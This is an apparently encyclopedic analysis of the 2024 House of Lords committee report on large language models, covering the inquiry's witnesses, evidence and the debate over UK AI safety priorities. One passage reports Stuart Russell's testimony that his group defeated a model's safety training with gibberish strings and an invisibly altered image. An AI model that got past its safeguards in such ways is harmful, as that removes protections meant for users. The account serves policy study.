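# The House of Lords committee report on large language models and generative AI (2024)

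## The committee, its inquiry and UK AI policy in 2023

*Large language models and generative AI* is a UK parliamentary report on the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published it on 2 February 2024, after an inquiry of almost seven months. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which is responsible for UK AI policy, had to respond to it. The committee looked three years ahead and expected the technology to bring very large changes. It supported the government's general plan for regulating the technology, but said ministers had recently focused too much on high-stakes AI safety and neglected commercial opportunities and more ordinary harms.

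### What a Lords committee can do

A select committee is a small group of members whom one of the Houses of Parliament appoints to look into a subject. Only backbenchers, members without a government post, may join. Most of the best-known committees sit in the House of Commons, where each shadows a government department. UK Parliament's *Select Committees* explains that committees in the Lords, the unelected upper chamber, cover broad themes and draw on members' professional experience. This committee's theme is the media, digital and the creative industries. It had already reported on the creative industries and on digital exclusion, and it considered AI with both in mind (paragraphs 64 and 67). That background helps explain why its report on AI has a whole chapter on copyright.

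Thirteen members put their names to the report, including the chair, Baroness Stowell of Beeston, a Conservative. No formal rule governs the political balance of a Lords committee, but UK Parliament's *Lords select committees* gives a typical mix for a committee of twelve: four Conservatives, four Labour members, two Liberal Democrats and two crossbenchers, who belong to no party. The Wikipedia entry *Communications and Digital Committee* lists members from all four groups in January 2023, and the Bishop of Leeds was also a member by the time of the report. The chair drafts the text and a majority must agree to it. Members who disagree may move amendments but may not publish a minority report. The report's criticism of the Conservative government therefore came from a cross-party committee with a Conservative chair, which made it harder to dismiss as party politics.

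The committee's main power is to "send for persons, papers and records", according to the House of Lords' *Select committees*, a chapter of the House's guide to its own procedure. Nearly all witnesses come voluntarily. The chair may propose a formal summons only as a last resort, when a witness has turned down repeated invitations and the inquiry cannot do without the evidence. If the witness still refused, the committee would report the refusal to the House as an apparent contempt. The power does not extend to people outside UK jurisdiction, which limits an inquiry into an industry that American firms lead. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how government works, says in its explainer *Select committees* that a committee also cannot force a government minister to attend. It adds that committees have no accepted means of enforcing a summons on anybody, and rely mostly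 on goodwill and the embarrassment that a refusal would cause.

The government must reply in writing to a committee's report, and has undertaken to do so within two months where possible. The House may then debate the report, often on a motion to "take note" of it, which has no binding effect. Ministers can reject every recommendation, provided they say so. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee is permanent, so it can return to a subject when it is dissatisfied with the government's reply, as it did with a further report on AI and copyright in March 2026.

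### What a large language model is

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on very large amounts of text to predict sequences. LLMs are foundation models that work with written language. Foundation models learn from large datasets and adapt to many different tasks. The committee's examples of LLMs were OpenAI's GPT, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's LLaMA, the leading systems of 2023.

A large language model (LLM) learns from its training text which pieces of language tend to go together, and uses those patterns to predict what comes next. Much office work consists of producing suitable sequences of words, and a model that predicts well enough can draft a letter, translate it, summarise a long document or write computer code. The characteristic weakness of LLMs is that they "hallucinate", giving invented answers that sound right. In paragraph 10, the committee attributed this partly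 to LLMs being built around probability and plausibility rather than factual accuracy.

Building a large language model is slow and expensive (paragraphs 12 and 13). The developer designs the software and collects text, often with web crawlers, which are programs that automatically gather the contents of websites. Pre-training then repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, or "weights", an enormous set of numbers, until its predictions come close to the real text. The developer may then fine-tune the model by training it further on less data of better quality, to improve it generally or adapt it to a specialised task. The weights hold what the model has learned, but even its developers often cannot trace how a particular question led to a particular answer, which is why these systems are commonly described as black boxes.

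The developer must then decide how much of the model to release. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's own service, and they usually learn little about its training data or methods. The developer of an open access model publishes the weights, and sometimes the code and data, so that other people can download the model, run it on their own machines and change it. Many people call such models "open source", but the committee avoided that term because people disagree about what it requires (paragraph 14).

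Language models range from closed to fully open, with many degrees of access in between. The committee reprinted a chart by Irene Solaiman, a policy specialist at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, that sorts well-known systems by how far their makers had released them. Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher are at the closed end because they were for internal research only. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and gave outsiders access to GPT-3 through an online interface. Meta's OPT was available for download, and BLOOM, built by the BigScience research collaboration, is at the fully open end.

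The difference matters most after release. The maker of a closed model can alter or withdraw it for every user at once, but the maker of an open access model has far fewer ways to recall or repair it because copies are on other people's computers (paragraph 31). Outsiders can inspect an open access model and build on it in ways they can't with a closed one, usually more cheaply. Some large firms own the whole chain from training to the finished app, but in many cases one company trains the base model, another customises it and a third sells the product (paragraph 15). The people who use that product may not know whose model it runs on.

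### The White Paper

The government already had a plan for AI when the inquiry began, and Antoniou (2024), in *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report*, a short legal note, describes the committee as setting its three-year forecast against that plan. The plan was a White Paper, the usual British name for a document in which ministers set out a policy. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) went to Parliament on 29 March 2023. DSIT proposed neither a general AI law nor a new AI regulator. It would instead give the UK's existing regulators, of which there are about 90, five principles to apply, each in its own field:

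- AI systems should be safe, secure and robust
- their makers and users should be open about them, and able to explain them, as far as the situation calls for
- they should treat people fairly
- someone should oversee them and answer for what they do
- people should be able to challenge an outcome and have harm put right

The reasoning was that risk depends on how AI is used. In her foreword the secretary of state, Michelle Donelan, compared a chatbot that summarises a long article with the same technology giving medical advice. A single set of rules for chatbots would probably be too strict for summarising or too lax for medical advice, whereas a medicines regulator already knows what can go wrong in medicine.

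The principles had no legal force. DSIT feared that rigid statutory requirements would hold back innovation and slow its own response to changes in the technology. It expected to give regulators a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles later, but only if the voluntary version proved inadequate.

Dozens of regulators interpreting five broad principles independently may contradict each other, and may neglect problems that fall outside all of their remits. To address this, DSIT planned "central functions", teams that would at first sit inside government and support the regulators. They would monitor how well the framework was working, assess AI risks across the whole economy and scan for new developments. They would also support test schemes for new products, educate businesses and the public, and keep the UK's approach compatible with rules abroad. The committee thought the success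 of the entire White Paper depended on these teams (paragraph 195). The plan did not cover copyright, skills or computing power (paragraph 70), all of which the committee went on to discuss at length.

During the rest of 2023 the government set up an expert taskforce on foundation models. It also hosted an international AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November, where it confirmed that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models.

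### The inquiry and its limits

The committee opened its inquiry on 7 July 2023, a little over three months after the White Paper. Its launch notice, *How will AI large language models shape the future* (2023), asked for written evidence by 5 September. The committee asked how LLMs would develop over the next three years, what opportunities and risks they would bring, whether the White Paper dealt with them adequately, and whether regulators had enough expertise and money. It also asked how the UK's approach compared with those of the EU, the US and China. Public hearings began in September and ended on 28 November. UK Parliament's *Large language models* records that the minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, appeared at the final hearing. By then the committee had heard 41 expert witnesses.

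In the launch notice, Baroness Stowell warned against letting the "most scary of predictions" about AI's future power distract from more pressing concerns. She also warned against jumping to conclusions amid the hype, but her first warning, given before the committee had questioned any witnesses, is very close to what it concluded about existential risk seven months later. A critic could fairly say that the chair had a leaning from the start. This does not mean the conclusion was wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at the evidence behind it.

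The committee deliberately kept its scope narrow. In paragraph 2 it explained that it had chosen LLMs as a "comparatively contained case study" of the issues around generative AI, the broader group of systems that produce text, images and other media. It wanted to concentrate on what was new about LLMs and avoid repeating the large existing literature on AI. It also chose a three-year horizon, which ends in February 2027 if counted from publication. That period is better suited to questions about fraud or market share than to dangers that some witnesses placed decades away.

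The committee considered whether Parliament should pass a comprehensive law aimed specifically at foundation models, but it treated wider legislation on AI governance as beyond its remit (paragraph 179). Its conclusion that extensive legislation was "not currently appropriate" (paragraph 187) therefore applies only to a law aimed solely at LLMs. The committee took no position on a general AI act, so quoting paragraph 187 as a parliamentary verdict against AI legislation in general overstates the committee's conclusion.

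### Too early or too late

The committee named its opening chapter after Goldilocks, who wanted her porridge neither too hot nor too cold. Technology often moves faster than policy, but the committee thought that with foundation models the gap was becoming acute and would keep widening (paragraph 7). A government that legislates early, when it understands little, may burden a young industry with rules that soon look absurd. If it waits until the harms are plain, companies will have built their businesses around the harmful practice, and undoing it may take years. Rachel Coldicutt of the consultancy Careful Industries made this point to the committee about online safety law (paragraph 183).

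Both of the committee's illustrations concern road transport. The "Red Flag Act" of 1865 required a person to walk ahead of a motor vehicle waving a red flag. Seatbelts date from 1885, but British drivers did not have to wear them until 1983. The vehicles of 1865 were steam engines, and the petrol car arrived only about twenty years later, so regulators can hardly be blamed for the first part of the delay over seatbelts. The examples show that excessive regulation and delayed regulation can both last a long time, but they don't help a government tell, in the middle of events, which mistake it is about to make. The committee did not claim to have a formula for this. It called the problem one of the defining challenges for the current generation of policymakers (paragraph 8) and offered its recommendations to help them deal with it.

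In its executive summary the committee reduced these to ten:

1. Prepare quickly for a long period of international competition and technological turbulence.
2. Guard against regulatory capture, in which rules or officials come to serve the firms they oversee. Make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy, and strengthen governance and transparency in DSIT and AISI.
3. Treat the arguments over open access and closed models with care. Review the security implications at pace, and make sure that new rules support competition.
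4. Rebalance the government's strategy towards opportunity and away from a narrow view of AI safety.
5. Boost opportunities through computing power, skills and support for companies that grow out of university research. Explore whether the UK should develop a "sovereign" LLM capability of its own.
6. Support copyright. Resolve the disputes definitively, with new legislation if necessary, let rightsholders check whether developers have used their work, and invest in large, high-quality training datasets.
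7. Address immediate risks, with faster action on cyber security, terrorism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation, and better safeguards on discrimination, bias and data protection.
8. Review catastrophic risks, which the summary defines as more than 1,000 UK deaths and tens of billions in financial damage, and introduce mandatory safety tests for high-risk high-impact models. Do not let exaggerated concern about existential risk, a threat to human life worldwide, distract from more immediate priorities.
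9. Empower regulators. Staff the central teams sooner, give some regulators powers to investigate and punish, publish guidelines that cut across sectors, and commission a legal review of liability.
10. Regulate proportionately, learning from the US, the EU and China without copying them, and start with accredited standards and common methods of auditing.

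## The evidence the committee heard and how it used it

The report's ten recommendations rest mostly on what people told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Members asked 41 witnesses 145 numbered questions in 13 public sessions. The committee also reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence, exchanged letters with ministers and ten regulators, and made two visits. It commissioned no experiments or surveys, so its findings depend on which witnesses it chose and how carefully it judged and used their answers.

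### Who gave evidence

Appendix 2 names the 41 witnesses without sorting them by type. Sorted by main employer, they fall into seven groups.

| Type of witness | Number | Where they worked |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 10 | Alan Turing Institute (2), Berkeley, Brunel, Cambridge, Columbia, Georgetown, Glasgow, Southampton, York |
| AI developers, including firms that host models | 9 | Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Google DeepMind, Hugging Face, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla.ai, Stability AI |
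| Other business | 9 | Air Street Capital, Applied XL, BT, Clifford Chance, Digital Catapult, Holistic AI, Logically, NCC Group, techUK |
| Government | 5 | DSIT (3), Frontier AI Taskforce, Government Office for Science |
| Regulators | 4 | Competition and Markets Authority, Equality and Human Rights Commission, Information Commissioner's Office, Ofcom |
| Civil society and think tanks | 2 | Ada Lovelace Institute, Center for Strategic and International Studies |
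| Rightsholders | 2 | Publishers Association, RELX |

A few witnesses fit two groups. Phil Blunsom is a professor at Oxford but counts as a developer because he appeared as chief scientist of Cohere, which builds and sells LLMs. John McDermid of York counts as an academic, although he also chaired the company Rapita Systems. The trade association techUK and the start-up accelerator Digital Catapult are counted under other business. Moving the doubtful cases would change a group's total by one or two, so business would still account for more than a third of the witnesses and civil society for almost none.

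The most obvious gap in the oral evidence is the shortage of witnesses from laboratories building the most advanced closed models. In paragraph 30 the committee associated these models with a small number of laboratories and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but only Google DeepMind sent a witness. OpenAI sent written evidence, and Anthropic does not appear in the witness list at all. Stability AI, Hugging Face, Mozilla.ai, Meta and IBM, which all advocated open access to models, gave oral evidence. Advocates of open access therefore outnumbered the leading closed-model laboratories at the hearings, although Microsoft, OpenAI's backer, also took part.

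Organisations that specialise in the dangers of advanced AI were also missing. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, appear only in footnotes citing their publications, so members had no chance to question them. No trade union appeared in person either, although the committee discussed which jobs AI might disrupt.

Rightsholders had two of the 41 seats at the hearings but were one of the largest groups in the written evidence. The submissions are numbered up to 120, and about 25 of the organisations that sent them represent or employ people who earn their living from copyright. These include publishers, news groups, and bodies representing authors, illustrators and musicians. Anyone could answer the public call for evidence. Open calls favour organisations with policy staff and money at stake, but this one also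 brought in groups that the hearings left out, such as the Open Data Institute and the fact-checking charity Full Fact.

### The adviser and the members' interests

The committee's specialist adviser was Michael Wooldridge, professor of computer science at Oxford and director of foundational AI research at the Alan Turing Institute. The institute supplied two witnesses and a written submission that the committee cited repeatedly. Wooldridge agreed with the institute not to disclose information about the inquiry, and not to do policy work on the inquiry's core topics until it ended. Appendix 1 describes his role as mainly technical advice.

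Wooldridge also declared a seat on the scientific advisory board of Mind Foundry, a software firm. Mind Foundry submitted evidence, and the committee quoted its warning against "ill-conceived and strict regulation" in paragraph 182. Appendix 1 records that Wooldridge made declarations to the committee throughout, but it gives no specific mitigation for this connection. Nothing suggests that he pressed either organisation's case. But the committee asked the government to be more open about how its AI advisers manage conflicts of interest, and the entry on Mind Foundry gives little detail by that standard.

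Of the thirteen members, four declared no relevant interests: Baroness Stowell, Lord Foster, Lord Griffiths and Baroness Healy. Six had links to the arts, publishing or the press:

- Baroness Featherstone had worked in the creative industries.
- Baroness Fraser sat on the boards of Creative Scotland and the British Library.
- Lord Hall chaired an orchestra and a documentary start-up.
- The Bishop of Leeds and Lord Lipsey were trustees of a literature charity and a music trust.
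- Baroness Wheatcroft chaired the *Financial Times*'s appointments and oversight committee, and the newspaper submitted evidence.

Lord Kamall's interests were in the technology sector. He advised the Startup Coalition, which also submitted written evidence, and had once sat on a techUK advisory panel. Lord Hall also advised a cloud technology company, and Lord Young had past professional dealings with BT. A committee on the creative industries will naturally attract people who know them, and the members declared these interests. Lord Kamall, for example, mentioned techUK just before he questioned its witness. Even so, almost half the committee had ties to one side of the copyright dispute, so the reasoning in that chapter is worth checking with particular care.

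### How much each kind of evidence can prove

In November 2023 the committee asked regulators about the central teams that DSIT had promised in March. Yih-Choung Teh of Ofcom, the communications regulator, was still unclear what shape they would take (paragraph 192). Teh was well placed to know whether DSIT had told Ofcom, so the committee's criticism of slow delivery is one of its best-supported findings.

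The committee's closest equivalent to a survey was its letters to ten regulators. UK Parliament's list of the inquiry's papers shows that Baroness Stowell wrote to them on 14 September, and they replied the following month. The replies let the committee compare the regulators' staffing and powers, although each regulator described its specialists differently. The ten were a small share of the 90 or so regulators on which the White Paper relied, and the committee did not pick them at random.

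Forecasts are much weaker evidence than estimates of past growth, even when they come from people who know the field well. The committee treated the two differently after its first hearing. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 12 September, Ian Hogarth, chair of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, estimated that the computing power behind a given model had grown 100 million-fold in a decade. The committee instead used a figure of 55 million from a DSIT paper (paragraph 16), which was sensible because a published figure is easier to check than one given from memory. But it kept Hogarth's forecast that computing power might grow up to another million-fold in the next decade, which could not be checked against any document.

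The committee sometimes wrote as though it could judge a forecast by how many witnesses agreed with it. Paragraph 131, on catastrophic risk, cites "the majority of our evidence", and the footnote lists two oral questions and five written submissions, three of them from developers. Witnesses were either invited or chose to write in, so a majority of them doesn't show what most experts think, and their reasons matter more than how many agreed.

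Lyric Jain ran Logically, a company that sells services against disinformation. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for the second panel on 19 September, he put the cost of Russia's 2016 campaign to influence the American election at $10 million to $20 million, and said experts believed such campaigns could now cost about $1,000. He also said that 60% to 80% of the original money had gone on creating and testing content, so at least $2 million of other costs would remain even if AI did all of that work for free. The $1,000 can plausibly cover only the material itself, and the committee narrowed the claim to "comparable disinformation materials" in paragraph 124. The committee described Logically's business but did not warn readers that the figure came from a company whose market grows with the threat.

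The committee relied on several government papers dated October 2023. Such papers draw on expertise and intelligence that outsiders lack, but one of them, an assessment of generative AI's security risks, looked ahead only to 2025, while the committee's own forecast ran to early 2027. The committee was also scrutinising the government, and when it asked whether the government was expanding its work against crime and disinformation, the government declined to give details and sent a list of existing programmes (paragraph 127).

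Some of the technical claims have much weaker support. The committee cited many preprints, which are research papers posted before peer review. This is hard to avoid in such a fast-moving field, and preprints at least set out their methods. But the committee also relied on online discussions. Its account of destructive cyber tools in paragraph 133 cites a post on the Effective Altruism Forum speculating about an unreleased OpenAI system. Its claim that small open models lag behind the largest ones on broad tests cites a question on Stack Exchange, a site where users answer one another's questions. Forum posts can contain good analysis, but the footnotes don't show which posts the committee had checked.

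The report also contains minor citation errors. Footnote 219 gives OpenAI's evidence the reference number of another organisation's submission. Footnotes 36 and 38 name different papers, but their web addresses contain the same paper number. These errors make the committee's work harder to check, but they do not overturn any of its findings.

Both visits took place in December, after the hearings had ended. At Intuit, a business software company, nine members met small firms that used AI for routine tasks. A week later, nine members watched demonstrations at Google and met researchers at University College London (UCL). David Barber, who directed UCL's Centre for Artificial Intelligence, told them he was alarmed by a fall in funded doctoral places, and he repeated the point in writing. The committee then asked ministers to review AI PhD funding (paragraph 95). Barber knew the subject well,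 and his own centre stood to gain from more funding. Readers can check the committee's use of the hearings against transcripts, but it published only a summary of what it heard on the visits.

### From answers to findings

On 12 September the Bishop of Leeds asked what the government should do over the next one to three years. Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, wanted it to make "open innovation and competition in AI an explicit policy objective" (Q 8). His company released open models and stood to gain from such a policy. In paragraph 41 the committee adopted part of his wording, recommending that the government "make market competition an explicit policy objective". It left out open innovation, the part that most directly served Stability AI, and added that it did not mean to favour open models over closed ones.

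A finding could also start with an idea that a member already had and tested at a hearing. At the same hearing, Baroness Harding pointed out to Hogarth that his taskforce's advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civic society. Hogarth answered that he had been in post for eleven weeks and that national security had to come first. He cited Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising GP, as a board member with a different point of view. His answer that he was dealing with the tasks in sequence was reasonable, but it did not explain why ethicists had to wait. The committee later urged the government to appoint ethicists and social scientists as advisers to AISI (paragraph 82).

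The report stated its finding on near-term security risks more firmly than the witness had. At the hearing on 19 September, Baroness Harding asked Chris Anley, chief scientist at the cyber security firm NCC Group, about risks that were already emerging or might emerge within three years. Anley said that, at the time, his firm had "little to no direct evidence" of AI in the attacks it dealt with itself, but its wider research had found anecdotal evidence of fake emails, fake websites and cloned voices. He judged the increase in risk "small to moderate".

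The committee reported that LLMs made attackers more efficient and lowered barriers to entry, without "game-changing capability leaps" (paragraph 116). It expected the most immediate risks of the next three years to have minor to moderate effects (paragraph 114), and formally concluded that the most immediate concerns came from making existing crime easier (paragraph 128). Anley's answer supports that conclusion as a description of September 2023, and the committee also cited regulators, other witnesses and a government paper. But he was mostly describing the present, and the committee used his answer as part of a forecast. It also left out his remark that his firm had hardly seen AI in its own cases, which makes the threat at the time look better documented than it was.

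Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who sat on the same panel, told members that his group had defeated a model's safety training with a string of gibberish and with an invisibly altered picture of the Eiffel Tower. He concluded that developers should be making safe AI systems from the start, rather than trying to "make AI systems safe" after the fact. The committee reported this accurately in paragraph 138, and in paragraph 142 it recommended that AISI find ways to encourage systems that are safe by design.

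The committee also cited Russell's answer for a different purpose in paragraph 77, where it questioned the government's growing focus on making "AI systems safe" at the expense of innovation and adoption. But Russell had objected to fixing safety too late, not to the government paying it too much attention, and later in the session he told members that there would be "benefits only if safety" (Q 28). The paragraph's footnote also cites other witnesses, including Wendy Hall of Southampton, who did object to the government's pivot, so the committee did not need Russell's answer to support its point and should not have cited it.

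### Whether the choice of witnesses tilted the conclusions

There is a fair case that the committee's choice of witnesses influenced its conclusions. It heard 18 people from business and two from civil society and think tanks, and then asked for more attention to commercial opportunity. It also described wider concerns about existential risk as exaggerated, without questioning any of the specialist organisations that take them most seriously.

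Lord Kamall was more positive. In the later Lords debate, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, he thanked the witnesses for "a range of views" (Kamall, 2024). As a member of the committee he was hardly neutral, but the transcripts partly support him. When Hogarth described a lack of technical expertise in government, Neil Lawrence of Cambridge, who had advised the government for years, told members that he felt "a little annoyed", a kind of challenge that written submissions rarely face.

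The balance of witnesses at the hearings was a poor guide to the committee's findings. Developers outnumbered rightsholders nine to two, but the committee sided with the rightsholders. This is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, given the written evidence and the members' own backgrounds. The committee's position on liability is a better test of its independence. Microsoft told the committee that developers could not deal with the risks of many uses of their models by other firms. The committee still concluded that developers bear some responsibility for their products (paragraph 209), and asked for a legal review of how far that responsibility extends.

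Witnesses with different interests also agreed on some points, and their agreement deserves more weight than any one witness's view. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for the second panel on 17 October records that Katherine Holden of techUK supported the White Paper, while Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, thought the UK lacked the conditions for it to succeed. Both told members that regulators needed more resources and good central support, and the committee agreed. But it used their evidence selectively, and did not recommend Holden's proposal that the central body be independent of ministers and report almost directly to Parliament.

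The three-year horizon probably shaped the report more than the choice of witnesses did. Baroness Stowell opened the first hearing by telling witnesses that members wanted to look at the "here and now", and more safety researchers would have faced the same questions. Their absence probably made little difference on fraud, competition or the readiness of regulators. It matters much more on existential risk, because there the committee made a forecast for the next ten years, beyond the three it had asked about (paragraph 155).

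## The claim that government had moved too far towards AI safety

In paragraphs 68 to 82 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee set out its case that government attention was shifting "too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety", meaning the dangers of the most powerful models. The committee still praised the AI Safety Summit and accepted that recent advances had called for rapid security checks. Baroness Stowell was blunter at the launch. In a statement that the law firm Burges Salmon reproduced, she warned against missing opportunities "out of caution for far-off and improbable risks". (Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms is a separate dispute.)

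The committee claimed that the government's priorities had changed during 2023 and that this change would eventually weaken the UK's position in AI safety as well. The evidence for the first claim is much better than the evidence for the second.

### How priorities changed in 2023

The committee's case starts with a timeline in paragraph 72.

| Date in 2023 | What the government did |
|---|---|
| 29 March | Announced a taskforce to build UK capabilities in foundation models |
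| 24 April | Promised the Foundation Model Taskforce £100 million to speed up UK capability, ensure "sovereign capabilities" and encourage the use of safe models |
| 7 June | Announced that the UK would host a global summit on AI safety |
| 18 June | Named the tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth as head of the taskforce |
| 7 July | Announced the end of the AI Council, an expert group whose job included promoting the growth and use of AI |
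| 7 September | Renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, to reflect its work on risk |
| 9 September | Disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body concerned with the benefits and ethics of data and AI |
| 1–2 November | Held the summit at Bletchley Park and confirmed that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute (AISI) |

The taskforce's history is the clearest sign of a change. In April its job was largely to help the UK build and use AI. By November those tasks had gone back to DSIT as ordinary policy work, while the new institute kept the testing and safety research. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told the committee that the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Its budget for 2023–24 and 2024–25 was £100 million, apparently the same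 money ministers had promised in April for a much wider purpose.

AISI was to receive about £400 million by the end of the decade. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, told the committee that this came to roughly £65 million a year, provided the institute kept showing its value, and that it would be spent "principally on people". But figures he sent ten days later showed that capital made up 86.6% of the £35.5 million budget for 2023–24, and the part that normally covers salaries only 13.4% (paragraph 73). The two statements may be compatible, because British public accounts class much research spending as capital, but the committee printed the figures without explaining the difference.

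The timeline mostly records names, appointments and advisory boards, so it is a poor guide to the rest of government. It leaves out two funding decisions from the same autumn that count against a shift towards safety. In October ministers put £117 million into 12 new centres for training AI doctoral students, according to a letter from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2024). In November they announced another £500 million for computing power, which the committee did not mention until paragraph 84.

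### What the witnesses said

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, had co-chaired a government review of AI in 2017 and sat on the AI Council. She told the committee that since March the government had "pivoted away to looking down the tunnel of safety and security risks". She thought the work on these risks was worth doing, but feared that the UK was slipping on skills, education and help for people whose jobs AI threatened. The UK had also dropped from third to fourth in an international index of readiness for AI, behind Singapore.

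Hall was well placed to describe how the government had stopped talking to its old advisers, but she acknowledged that she knew less about what officials were doing. She had received no regular updates since the council closed, and could not tell members whether a functioning AI strategy existed. She also said that public money for AI research and doctoral training was continuing: "It is not like everything has stopped." Jeremy Silver of Digital Catapult agreed that it was "a question of degree", though he had seen officials leave other work with his organisation to prepare for the summit. Paragraph 74 gives Hall's criticism without her caveats, although paragraph 78 lists some programmes that had continued.

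The Open Data Institute, a non-profit that works on access to data, had a different complaint. It told the committee that the summit's agenda reflected a narrow view of AI risk, shaped largely by big technology firms. A critic with this view could want more safety work, but on a wider range of harms. Hall partly agreed, since she thought regulating facial recognition mattered more than managing the risks of generative AI. The committee included this complaint in its own call for a "rebalance" towards both commercial opportunity and near-term risk, but the two compete for the same money and officials.

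Hogarth gave the same answer about opportunities as he had about ethicists, that national security had to come first. He told the committee that being late could be costly, and cited WannaCry, a cyberattack that did £90 million of damage and disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts. He said the state could turn to the opportunities once it had such threats under control. But less than two months later, the government moved the work on opportunities out of his organisation.

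The government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, told the committee that she could see why people made this criticism, because her part of government had spent so much of the summer on the summit. She denied that other work had stopped, and said plenty of people in government wanted to balance present harms such as bias, longer-term dangers and the "massive opportunities".

Camrose conceded that the emphasis had moved to safety after the White Paper ("I do acknowledge that") and said he wished ministers could talk about safety and innovation with equal emphasis. But he did not accept that one came at the other's expense, since people would adopt AI only if it was safe. He also denied that the AI Council had failed to warn ministers about LLMs. He said that its members' terms had ended and that a body that met every quarter was too slow, so DSIT now consulted a pool of experts as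 needed. That may well be more agile, but experts whom ministers consult when they choose are less able to tell them something they don't want to hear. Hall wanted a new independent council for this reason. The committee asked only for secondments and for a broader set of advisers to AISI (paragraph 82).

The minister's own admission makes the shift in emphasis hard to dispute. Whether it went too far is a matter of judgement, and the committee never said what the right balance would be.

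### Does leadership in safety need a strong industry?

The committee concluded that long-term leadership in safety "requires a thriving commercial and academic sector", and paragraphs 75 and 76 give three reasons. First, people learn how advanced models work mainly by building them, so a country that builds none will lack the skills to test them, as Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai argued. Second, the best specialists will take better offers abroad if the UK has too few good firms and university posts. Third, a country without a strong AI sector loses influence over the standards that others write, as the Royal Academy of Engineering warned.

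Hogarth's evidence supports the first two steps. He said that private companies had driven most of the advances of the past decade, and that when he arrived in DSIT it had one researcher with a background in machine learning. He was recruiting people who could earn ten times as much by staying in the private sector.

But he had recruited ten specialists after eleven weeks, and AISI had 30 by April 2024, according to the government's formal reply (Donelan, 2024). In the same month, the UK and the United States agreed to develop tests for advanced models together. The UK had no British-owned company at the front of the field, though it did have Google DeepMind in London and good universities. The early record therefore fits a weaker version of the argument, that a safety institute needs a supply of experts but their previous employers do not have to be British.

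Hall's evidence casts some doubt on the third step. She told members that neither the UK nor the EU had any of the leading AI companies, but thought they could still lead through the "soft power of governance and regulation". Silver was more doubtful that the UK should try to be an "arbiter". The committee did not compare countries with strong and weak AI industries to find out who was right.

Ministers also made a causal argument, but in the opposite direction. Donelan told the committee in November 2023 that AISI would make advanced AI safer and so "pave the way" for its wider use. Both arguments may be correct, in which case neither settles how to divide the next £100 million, and timing may matter more. A government can set up a testing team in months, while a commercial sector takes many years to grow, so ministers had good reason to start with the team. The committee's long-term worry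 still stands, because an institute that relies on experts trained elsewhere will have to keep attracting them.

### What the spending figures show

The government answered the claim of imbalance largely by citing its spending. In its April 2024 reply, it said it had invested over £3.5 billion in UK AI since 2014, including £1.5 billion for computing, £290 million for skills, £370 million in AI companies through the British Business Bank and £100 million for AISI. On these figures, safety looks like a small part of the investment, since AISI received about 3% of the total and computing received 15 times as much as AISI.

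The comparison sets a decade of spending on everything else against two years of spending on AISI. The annual averages are about £350 million for AI and £50 million for AISI, which raises safety's share from 3% to roughly 14%. This is only a rough guide, because much of the £3.5 billion was recent. In October 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*, a written parliamentary answer (Camrose, 2023), put the total since 2014 at over £2.5 billion. The total therefore grew by about £1 billion in six months, and the £500 million that ministers announced for computing in November could account for half of that. The items listed in the reply also add up to only about £2.5 billion, which leaves some £1 billion unexplained.

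Much of the computing money had been promised but not yet spent. In her covering letter, Donelan counted the £1.5 billion among sums the government had "invested" over the last decade, but in the reply the government said it had "committed" the money during 2023.

A total since 2014 also cannot show whether priorities changed in 2023. Stowell (2024) made this objection in a letter of 2 May, dating the pivot to between April 2023 and January 2024 and noting that many of the initiatives in the reply were older. She was right about £900 million of the computing money, which dates from March 2023. But the other £500 million and the £117 million for doctoral training fall within the period she gave, and together they exceed AISI's £400 million for the whole decade. In a further letter, Donelan (2024) insisted that the government was pursuing "a balanced strategic approach".

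The spending is therefore evidence against any suggestion that ministers had abandoned innovation. It is a poor measure of attention, which was the committee's main complaint, because the totals don't include the time that officials and the prime minister spent on AI. The categories also overlap, since researchers can use the same supercomputer to build a product or to test a model for dangers. Private investors already had good reasons to pay for commercial AI. Microsoft alone had promised £2.5 billion for UK data centres over three years. Safety testing in the public interest attracts far less private money, so a government could reasonably give it a larger share of public funds than its share of spending across the industry.

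### Computing, skills and a "sovereign" model

The committee welcomed the government's computing projects but thought the state could not keep up with the largest companies. It wanted energy-saving incentives for private investment, and access to computing on fair terms for researchers and small firms (paragraphs 92 and 93). Muffy Calder of the University of Glasgow had told members that university research on LLMs needed a shared national resource. In its reply, the government pointed to the £300 million already going into the AI Research Resource, a network based on new supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge. It also planned an "exascale" machine in Edinburgh, able to perform a billion billion calculations a second.

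On skills, the committee asked for more retraining (paragraph 67) and for a review of AI doctoral funding. The government partly confirmed the committee's fears about doctoral funding when it replied that public money would cover fewer students through the training centres because of inflation and higher student stipends. It hoped that private sponsors would make up the difference. Stowell wrote back that ministers had still not said whether the way they allocated the money left a gap at a few leading universities that foreign funders might fill. Donelan replied that it did not, though she acknowledged that many excellent proposals went unfunded.

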